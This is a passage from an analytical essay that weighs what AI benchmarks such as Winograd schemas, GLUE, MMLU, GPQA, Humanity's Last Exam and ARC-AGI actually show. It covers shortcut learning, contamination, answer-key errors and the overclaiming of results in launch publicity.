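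"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" still maintained that machines need common sense and lacked it. It said that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards the larger problem. This part of the argument is weaker. The paper cited nonsensical answers from language models, garbled speech transcription and blundering robots, all of which described the technology of the time. It also relied on work by Elazar and colleagues, but acknowledged that this work covered only models fine-tuned on the task, not models like GPT-3 that had done nearly as well without fine-tuning. A bad test of common sense can't show whether a system has it, so the claim that machines lack it needed separate evidence, which goes out of date as models improve.

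### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid the narrowness of a single task by combining nine, most of which already existed, into GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another, and a model's overall score was its average across all nine. They argued that language technology must be general to be useful, and offered GLUE as a tool for evaluating models across varied tasks. That is roughly a progress claim, although the name suggests a measure of general understanding.

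One of GLUE's nine tasks consisted of Winograd schemas rewritten as pairs of statements, and early models built on BERT did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. Overall GLUE scores, however, rose quickly. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that the best average had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019. It also reported a human baseline of 87.1, based on the majority answers of non-expert online workers who learnt each task from short instructions and 20 examples. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4.

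Nangia and Bowman called their baseline conservative. The comparison also favoured the models because they could train on almost 400,000 labelled examples for the largest task. BERT struggled when the researchers limited it to small amounts of training data. The 2019 result therefore showed that a heavily trained model could beat briefly trained people at these tasks, but it is weak evidence about which of them understands English better.

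Many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE in 2019, with eight harder tasks, again including Winograd schemas. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) called the benchmark a "hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding in English. The researchers expected that much higher scores would require substantive innovations in machine learning. This time they included a human baseline from the start, which was 89.8, while their best model scored 71.5. They took the human scores for four tasks from earlier studies. For the other four, they hired online workers and gave them a short training phase.

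Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the SuperGLUE human baseline in January 2021, scoring 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as a combination of several. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2021) says the model was by no means at a human level of language understanding, because people can use what they know to handle a new task with little or no demonstration. The developers had an incentive to boast, so their caution carries some weight. However, SuperGLUE was not designed to measure the ability they named, learning from few examples.

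### Right answers from overlapping words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* how a model could use a shortcut to do well on MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. In MNLI, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers suspected that models answered "it follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. This shortcut often gives the right answer, as when the first sentence is "The judge and the actor danced" and the second is "The actor danced."

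The HANS test contained 30,000 sentence pairs, with 1,000 template-generated examples of each of 30 types. The second sentence in each pair used only words from the first. It followed from the first in half the pairs, so a model that used the shortcut of treating reused words as a sign that it followed would score 50%. The test covered three versions of this shortcut, from reusing words in any order to reusing a complete phrase. BERT, the best of the four models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, scored 84% on MNLI and about 55% on HANS.

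| What the second sentence reuses | A pair where it does not follow | BERT's score when it follows | BERT's score when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

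If the sentences had merely confused BERT, it would have scored about 50% in both columns. Instead, it was almost always right when the shortcut worked and almost always wrong when it didn't, which is strong evidence that it was using the shortcut. Doing so had hardly lowered its score on ordinary MNLI questions. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that supported the any-order version of the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, and the test questions had the same gap because they came from the same kind of source. The models did much better when the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training data, which suggests that the problem lay largely in the original data.

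HANS shows that a high score does not establish understanding, because a model that understood the sentences would be unlikely to conclude that the doctor paid the actor from a sentence in which the actor paid the doctor. It does not show that BERT used this shortcut on every MNLI question, or that its other GLUE scores were meaningless.

### Whether any data set can measure general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that fixing the data, one possible response to HANS, would not justify the claim that a benchmark measures general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, of *Sesame Street*, visits a museum said to contain everything in the world, where the last door is marked "everything else" and leads outside. They compared GLUE and the ImageNet collection of photographs to this museum.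 Any data set is finite, comes from particular places and reflects its makers' choices, so it can't represent a general ability such as understanding language. They recommended that researchers test systems for specific, well-defined abilities.

A benchmark's finiteness alone doesn't rule out generalising from its scores, since we generalise from exams and opinion polls, which are also finite. Generalising is reasonable when we know what the questions are a sample of. GLUE was vulnerable here because its varied tasks were chosen mostly from those available, and nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language to sample from. The criticism therefore defeats the suggestion in GLUE's name that it measures general language understanding, but leaves its use for comparing models on those nine tasks more or less intact.

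Samuel Bowman, who helped to create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought that benchmarks were worth repairing. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, called evaluation on many language tasks "broken", because unreliable and biased systems scored so high that better ones had no room to show it. They wanted benchmarks to meet four conditions:

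- **Validity.** A system that does better on the test should really be better at the task, across the full range of language the task involves.
- **Reliable answers.** The answer key should be free of mistakes, and should not penalise a system for choosing one of several reasonable answers.
- **Enough questions.** The test should be large enough to detect the small differences that separate good systems.
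- **Attention to bias.** The benchmark should expose harmful social biases and give developers a reason to reduce them.

Bowman and Dahl also criticised choosing questions because current models get them wrong. This guarantees low scores, but the test may leave out abilities that models have properly learnt and keep questions that are difficult only because they are ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer. AFLite, the filter used to build WinoGrande, is open to a similar objection because it removes questions that simple classifiers answer easily, whether or not those classifiers are exploiting a flaw in the data.

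### Later models on original and altered questions

*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on WinoGrande's English questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, slightly above the human 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6% with very little time to reason, and GPT-5 scored 83.5% with its reasoning switched off. While translating the test, the researchers found that 89 of its 1,767 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Someone who guessed on those 89 and answered the rest correctly would score about 97.5%, so perhaps half of Claude's errors came from these faulty questions. Stronger models have come out since, but the test has little room left to measure their improvement.

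The Estonian translation also serves as an altered version of the test, with new wording, Estonian names and some changed settings, such as an island with junipers instead of a desert with cacti. Claude scored 93.7% on it, and the five commercial models scored on average only 0.4 points lower than in English. This is good evidence that they had not simply memorised the English sentences, although the translators also fixed the faulty questions, which probably made the drop smaller. An open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 83.4% to 71.4%, which may reflect weak Estonian rather than weak common sense.

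Studies of older open models found them more fragile. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande questions so that the missing word came last. The largest LLaMA 2 model's score fell from 78% to 70%, and on 100 of the original Winograd questions it fell from 88% to 66%. The larger drop on the older questions could be because the model had memorised some of them, and one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original challenge. But Gevers and colleagues also changed the scoring, from the probability the model gave to the words after the blank to the probability it gave to the answer itself. They acknowledged that this could explain the drop, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of it came from the rewording.

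*Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) tested whether a system that can work out what hard pronouns refer to can also do so for easy ones. Language models that did well on Winograd schemas did relatively poorly on some pronouns from ordinary texts that people consider easier, so a high schema score did not guarantee that these models were good at pronouns in general. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) likewise found that models beat earlier systems on standard tests but often failed after slight changes that would not trouble a person.

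Newer models still make some mistakes on questions about everyday situations. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense trick questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on questions with an unstated physical constraint, at 73%, while the best models got everything right in several other categories. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored only 47%, below the much smaller and older GPT-4o Mini at 73%. These questions are designed to mislead, whereas a good Winograd schema is so natural that readers don't notice the ambiguity. People fall for trick questions too, so a wrong answer to one is weaker evidence of missing common sense than a wrong answer to a Winograd schema.

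## MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: exam questions as evidence of expertise

Almost any adult can do Winograd schemas and most of GLUE's tasks. By 2020 models had nearly caught up with people on SuperGLUE, so some researchers turned to questions that people have to study for years to answer. Exams are appealing as AI tests because the questions often already exist, a program can mark the answers, and people think they know what a good mark means. But a candidate who does well in a medical licensing exam has usually been to medical school and can do many things that the exam doesn't test. A model with the same mark may or may not be able to do them.

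### What MMLU was supposed to require

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test usually known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

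According to the MMLU abstract, models that reach high accuracy "must possess extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability". The paper later adds that successful models should be "well-rounded" and develop "expert-level problem solving ability", and that the test is likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". These statements imply that a model without the ability could not score high, so a high score would be enough to show that a model has it.

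Hendrycks and colleagues had better grounds for this claim than GLUE's makers would have had. Training on GLUE's own tasks had let models pick up shortcuts, as BERT did with overlapping words, but MMLU gives a model at most five worked examples per subject. The researchers also checked for contamination. If GPT-3 had memorised some of the questions, it would have predicted their wording and answered them unusually well, so the subjects with the most predictable wording should have had the highest scores, but they didn't. This check covered only GPT-3, and later models would train on far more of the web that the questions came from. The researchers promised to publish a list of their sources to make contamination less likely.

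MMLU's human baseline was a composite. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. For expert level, the researchers used the 95th percentile of people who take the real exams, a mark that only one candidate in 20 beats. On the medical licensing exam, this was about 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess", and the overall estimate came to 89.8%. Nobody had scored 89.8% on the test, and probably nobody could, since one person would have to be a first-rate lawyer, doctor, physicist and accountant.

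GPT-3 scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. Both were below expert level in every subject, and GPT-3's results were uneven. It got 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, and it did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It was close to chance on some questions of law and morality. This worried the researchers, who thought future systems would need to do well on such questions to be aligned with human values. GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with the average differing by up to 24 percentage points.

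Someone who passes college medicine can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, so an examiner doesn't need to check. GPT-3, however, did better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly treated this unevenness as a reason to test many subjects. But it was also a reason to doubt that an expert-level score would mean the same thing for a model as for a person, and the claim made at launch didn't account for that.

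### The 90% mark

Developers who used MMLU also repeated the claim about what it measured. *UL2* (2022), which introduced a Google language model, said that strong performance on MMLU "requires extensive world knowledge as well as problem solving skills". The model scored only 39.2%, so even if the claim was true, the result was little evidence that the model had such knowledge or skills.

In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The human expert score was an estimate of 89.8% from 2020. The standard error for a score of 90% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions is about 0.25 percentage points, which is larger than Gemini's lead, and that doesn't account for the guesswork in the human estimate. The result also depended on how the model was tested. Google had the model reason through each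 question 32 times and give the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual five example questions in the prompt and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4's 86.4%.

Once several models had passed 90% on MMLU, the test had little left to measure. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Someone who knew everything would therefore score about 93.5%, or 95% with average luck on the faulty questions. Error rates varied by subject, with faults in 57% of the virology questions checked and 26% of those on logical fallacies. Re-scoring models on the checked questions changed their rankings in several subjects. A gap of one point between two models in the low nineties may reflect little more than how each handles mistakes in the answer key.

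The claim about knowledge has held up fairly well. Contamination probably raised some scores, but leaked answers are unlikely to explain a rise from 44% to 90% across 57 subjects, and models that score that high know enough about the world that the claim isn't misleading. The claim about expert-level problem solving was weaker from the start. Lawyers and doctors don't usually have four options that include the right answer, and the makers had offered no evidence that people or models who choose well can also solve problems without the options.

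MMLU has largely dropped out of use for comparing leading models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, among the "legacy" evaluations on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The page doesn't list the original MMLU, though its additional tests still include Global-MMLU-Lite, a short multilingual version.

### GPQA and the "PhD-level" label

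David Rein and colleagues made a much more modest claim for GPQA, released in November 2023. They wanted to study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. For example, a model might propose a way to make a new drug to people who don't know enough chemistry to tell whether it would work. One proposed remedy is to have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. To test whether such a method leads judges to the truth, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer alone but someone else can.

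Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts who had PhDs in the same field, or were working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they typically spent more than half an hour on each question and could use the web freely. Rein and colleagues therefore called the questions "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person couldn't look up the answers. Levesque had used the same word for Winograd schemas, but with programs in mind.

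The gap between experts' 65% and non-experts' 34% is good evidence that the questions require specialist training, at least in people. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of evidence, a difference between groups that ought to differ. GPQA reports the gap to show that non-experts could stand in for the supervisors of a more capable machine. It doesn't offer a high score as proof of a model's general reasoning, though its full title calls the benchmark "graduate-level".

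The broader claims about expertise came from the companies. Before announcing its o1 model in September 2024, OpenAI asked experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, 198 of the benchmark's most reliable and difficult questions. The model scored about 78% and the experts about 70%, so OpenAI said that o1 exceeded human PhD-level accuracy on the benchmark. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some of the problems one would expect a PhD to solve. This was a fair reading of the result, but at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. GPQA could not have supported that comparison because it covers only three subjects.

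Some launch tables label a score with the name of an ability instead of the name of the test. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk from late 2025, Reuel discusses Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a GPQA score of 87% as the result for "graduate level reasoning", and notes that other developers do the same. One reader might conclude from this that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework, but the two conclusions need very different evidence. Reuel doubts that GPQA measures graduate-level reasoning at all, because it consists of multiple-choice questions in three fields and doesn't necessarily test reasoning.

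She is right that a GPQA score is not enough to establish graduate-level reasoning, but I think it is still some evidence of reasoning.

Skilled non-experts struggled with GPQA even when they could search the web, which suggests that most of its questions take more than looking up a fact. But this evidence comes from people, and Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim only once someone has validated the test for the kind of system taking it. GPQA's multiple-choice questions also don't test the ability to do original research, which a PhD certifies.

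Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation too. Despite models' high scores, the data set is still useful for its original purpose of testing how people can oversee a machine that knows more than they do. In 2023 the best system built on GPT-4 scored 39%, little better than the non-experts, so it was a poor stand-in for such a machine. A model that scores 87% is a good stand-in, and researchers can judge an oversight method by whether it helps a non-expert catch the 13% of answers that the model gets wrong.

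### Humanity's Last Exam and its small print

In January 2025 Hendrycks, by then executive director of the Center for AI Safety, released another exam, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with Scale AI, a data company he also advised. At launch, HLE had 3,000 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them researchers or professors.

Scale AI announced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as "what might be the ultimate test", meant to evaluate whether AI had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge capabilities" across many fields. The press went further. The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a syndicated New York Times column, presented the test as a new reason to be nervous about AI. eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity’s Ultimate Intelligence Test?* reported that HLE assessed "general intelligence and ethical reasoning" and, wrongly, that it included problems with no single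 correct answer. HLE's makers banned open-ended questions and required every answer to be short and checkable.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge of current science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence. They said HLE might be the last academic exam that models need to take, but was far from the last benchmark for AI.

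This is still a sufficiency claim, but it is narrow and addresses the conclusions readers were most likely to jump to. Everyone saw the name, but only people who opened the paper would have seen this claim. Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* defended the name by saying that this would probably be the last general knowledge test people could write and mark without AI's help. Few people who hear the name will take it as a prediction about exam-writing.

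### Keeping the questions that models fail

The makers chose questions largely by whether models got them wrong:

1. A contributor submitted an original question with its answer and a full explanation.
2. Several leading models tried it. The question went forward only if they failed or, on a multiple-choice question, did worse on average than guessing.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on the questions that survived and helped contributors to improve them.
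4. The organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

For Humanity's Last Exam, more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They kept some questions private to check later whether models had merely learnt the public ones.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the paper. The calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better.

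| Model | Score on HLE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after release) | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 25.3% | 50% |

"Humanity's Last Exam" says that the low scores reveal a marked gap between models and human experts, but it also says that they are partly by design, because the organisers removed questions that leading models could answer. Professors would also score low on a test made up only of questions they had failed. DeepSeek R1's 8.5% is somewhat better evidence of a gap, because the model came out in the same month as the test, too late to be used in choosing the questions.

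The filter also distorts the calibration figures. Suppose a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence, which is perfect calibration. If the organisers keep only the questions it gets wrong, it will look wildly overconfident. GPT-5's calibration error of 50% is more worrying than GPT-4o's 89%, because GPT-5 was not used to select the questions and was still badly overconfident.

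A Texas A&M (2026) story says that Humanity's Last Exam highlights "how much knowledge remains uniquely human". The exam is made up of questions that models had failed, so it can show that some such questions exist but not how much knowledge only humans have. At launch, Hendrycks claimed only that there were "still some expert closed-ended questions" that models could not answer.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

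Selecting questions that models fail also tends to keep those with wrong answer keys, as Bowman and Dahl warned in 2021. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to find them.

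Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the whole solution, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers ran a bug bounty that ended in March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that they then removed correctly flagged errors and questions that were easy to look up, and settled on 2,500 questions. Models' scores hardly changed after these revisions.

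In summer 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the exam's answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically inert.

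Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a sample in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one expert's objection was enough to count as disagreement. They argued that several experts need to look at each question, because one reviewer often misses evidence that another knows about. This reasonably explains part of the difference, and since HLE accepts questions from unpublished research, the literature can't settle every dispute. But an 18% disagreement rate is still high for a test whose makers describe its answers as unambiguous. FutureHouse's figure doesn't apply to the whole exam, since chemistry, biology and medicine make up only 18% of it.

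*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. It confirmed 668 as written, revised 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain because it could not establish whether they were correct. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. The original scores therefore made models look further behind experts than they were.

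If about 15% of the original answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model that scores 95% has probably been exposed to the answer key.

### Scores since the launch

GPT-5's 25.3% is for the model without help. xAI had announced 44.4% for Grok 4 a month earlier, in July 2025, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* noted, but for a version that used tools and several copies of the model at once. Science 2.0 later put Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 40%, and complained that many of the questions were merely obscure. The complaint is partly fair. The makers' guidelines allow trivia and local customs, and one of their published examples asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Knowing the answer is evidence of wide reading but hardly of "deep reasoning skills", which the paper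 claims to test only with its mathematics questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The new set addresses two of the complaints by cleaning up the questions and distinguishing recall of an obscure fact from completion of a hard proof.

The makers of HLE have become more cautious. For the *Nature* version, Phan and colleagues dropped the full name from the title and explained that they would use only the initials. The original abstract presented HLE as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, and the new one leaves out "final". They kept the statement of what a high score would not show, and now say they hope to hasten the move to more open-ended tests. They are also preparing HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting. The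 best score in the paper was 25.3% when they made these changes, so high scores had not forced them to retreat from their earlier claims.

Outside readers still treat Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a symbolic test. In *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, Sandle (2026) warns against taking success on older tests as a sign that machines are approaching human-level cognition, and treats HLE as the exam they have yet to pass. The warning is sound, but it applies to HLE as much as to MMLU.

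*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts instead of expert questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. The researchers chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It does show that a model can do well on expert questions and still be unreliable at tasks too simple to include in an expert's exam, as GPT-3 was at arithmetic.

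### What had changed since MMLU

Hendrycks helped to lead both MMLU and HLE, and HLE's launch claim is clearly the better one. In 2020 he and his colleagues wrote that success would take expert-level problem solving, but they didn't say what a high score would leave open. The 2025 claim covered only closed-ended questions. He had also become warier about how long a test would stay difficult for models. At the launch of HLE he recalled that the best model had scored below 10% on MATH, his 2021 benchmark of competition mathematics, and that few people had predicted scores above 90% three years later. He said "We will see how long that lasts" about the questions that models still couldn't answer.

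HLE was also better protected against leaks. Its questions were original and came with a private set for comparison, while MMLU's came from public websites. The answer keys, however, had not improved. The audits found faults in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions and disagreement over about 15% of HLE's. Their methods differ and HLE's questions are harder to check, but keeping only the questions that models failed almost certainly made its answer key less reliable.

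The publicity had also become less careful. The name "Massive Multitask Language Understanding" is dull but describes the test's format, whereas "Humanity's Last Exam" suggests a conclusion about humanity that the paper rejects.

HLE also lacks a human baseline. MMLU's human baseline of 89.8% was partly guesswork, but readers could see how the researchers had arrived at it. "Humanity's Last Exam" compares models with "the expert human frontier" without reporting how any group of experts scored. Contributors can presumably answer their own questions, but that doesn't tell us how a typical specialist would do on the other questions in the same field. A model at 40% is far behind specialists if they would average 90%, but already ahead if they would average 30% because so many of the questions are about somebody else's narrow topic. The GPQA researchers had measured this for their own test by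 asking other people in the field to take it.

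## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles meant to resist memorisation

MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam reward knowledge, which a model can acquire by training on more text. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a test that required hardly any knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids.

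### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless we know how the system acquired it. Developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so a chess program can play well without general ability, as Deep Blue did. Chollet thought this also answered the complaint about the AI effect, that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People who denied that chess programs were intelligent were not changing their standard, because skill at chess had only ever been evidence of intelligence in humans.

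He defined intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, and each task contributes roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has met or its developers could have planned for. Suppose two systems start with 100 units of prior knowledge and become equally good at equally difficult tasks, one after 100 units of experience and the other after 9,900. The denominator is prior knowledge plus experience, which is 200 for the first system and 10,000 for the second. The first is therefore 50 times as intelligent on this measure, although an ordinary benchmark would give both the same score.

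### How a puzzle works

In one ARC puzzle, the first grid shows a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and the second shows the red shape moved until it touches the blue one. The solver sees a few such pairs (3.3 on average across ARC), then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second.

Suppose that in the first pair the red shape moves three cells to the right. "Move red three cells right" fits that pair. If the red shape moves five cells down in the next pair, the solver needs a rule that covers both, such as "move red towards blue until they touch". That rule is no help with the next puzzle, which may involve completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the shape that appears most often.

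The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, though the solver gets more than one attempt. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge required to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which young children have. It includes object persistence, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals. He mostly avoided generating puzzles with a program, because anyone who figured out how the program worked could solve all the puzzles it made. He also kept 200 puzzles private.

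### What a solution would show

Chollet proposed that people would be able to program a human-level ARC solver by showing it a handful of examples, and that it could then do a wide range of tasks that normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems rather than use what one has already learnt. He gave two reasons for expecting such a wide range. People's scores on similar puzzles in IQ tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks, and an ARC solver would share our core knowledge, so it should be useful for much the same things.

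The first reason is weak by Chollet's own standard. IQ puzzles are informative about people because people solve them with a general ability, and he had just argued that we can't assume a machine does the same. The claim therefore depended on whether ARC had ruled out other ways of solving its puzzles.

François Chollet acknowledged that his claims for ARC might be wrong. He called them "highly speculative" and compared them with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring broader abilities. He also listed several weaknesses in the test. Nobody had established that ARC scores predict anything outside it. The puzzles might overlap enough to allow a shortcut, which he expected public contests to expose quickly. He had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle required. The format was also too closed, and he thought a better test would let the solver ask for new examples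 and learn from feedback.

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency, but an ARC score is just the share of puzzles solved. The test fixes how many examples come with each puzzle, but not how much training a system has had beforehand.

### "The only formal benchmark of AGI"

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored 5%. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes and a grand prize for reaching 85%.

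On its home page in September 2024, ARC Prize called the test "the only formal benchmark of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and said that progress towards AGI had "stalled". The organisers had added "AGI" to ARC's name, they said, to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt recalls Knoop saying in private that a solution to ARC "will change the world".

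The home page did not say that a system scoring 85% would be AGI, and it described benchmarks as a way to measure progress. But it left out the paper's doubts about ARC, which Chollet had called a work in progress whose validity nobody had established. *NSA Joins the Conversation and New $1m AGI Prize*, an item in the newsletter Signal to Noise, told readers that beating the test would, for its creators at least, mark the arrival of AGI. The publicity also treated language models' low scores as proof that they could not adapt to new problems, which assumed that any system able to adapt would score well. The paper had made that claim more cautiously.

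### The o3 result

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles using six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% using 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computation. ARC Prize later put the cost at about $26 a puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second, and said it had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Only the first run met the spending limit for the public leaderboard. The higher score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it does not establish that o3's true rate was above 85%.

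OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed that, but Chollet had said in 2019 that a typical person needs no practice. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

ARC Prize called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. This in effect withdrew the claim that progress had stalled. ARC Prize also said that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 was not AGI. Even with the most computation, o3 had failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, many of them easy for people. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the benchmark's planned successor.

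According to the same post, ARC Prize had said "dozens of times this year" that the test was not an acid test for AGI, but the post quoted none of those statements. Earlier texts partly support this. The 2019 paper said that the broad claim might be entirely wrong. On 6 December 2024, two weeks before the o3 result, ARC Prize warned that the private set was small and that around 10,000 submissions might have led entrants to overfit to it. It added that contestants had already solved nearly half of these puzzles, and that many of the puzzles carried little signal about general intelligence. Neither passage says outright that a pass would fall short of AGI, but both show that the makers doubted the test before o3 beat it. They had also been working on a successor since 2022, so they did not invent their caution in response to o3, although the page most people saw did not mention it.

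On the day of the result, Chollet offered a different criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) announced in January that future versions would aim to shrink this gap between people and AI to zero. Under this criterion, no score on a single test can show AGI, which makes it a safer claim than the one from 2019. It also lets the makers respond to any high score with another test, as long as they can still find tasks on which people do better.

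After o3, ARC Prize required entrants to its leaderboard to report efficiency, starting with cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and took this as support for Chollet's definition. Cost per puzzle is worth knowing, but Chollet's formula defines efficiency in terms of prior knowledge and experience, and he mentioned computation only as a possible addition.

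### ARC-AGI-2

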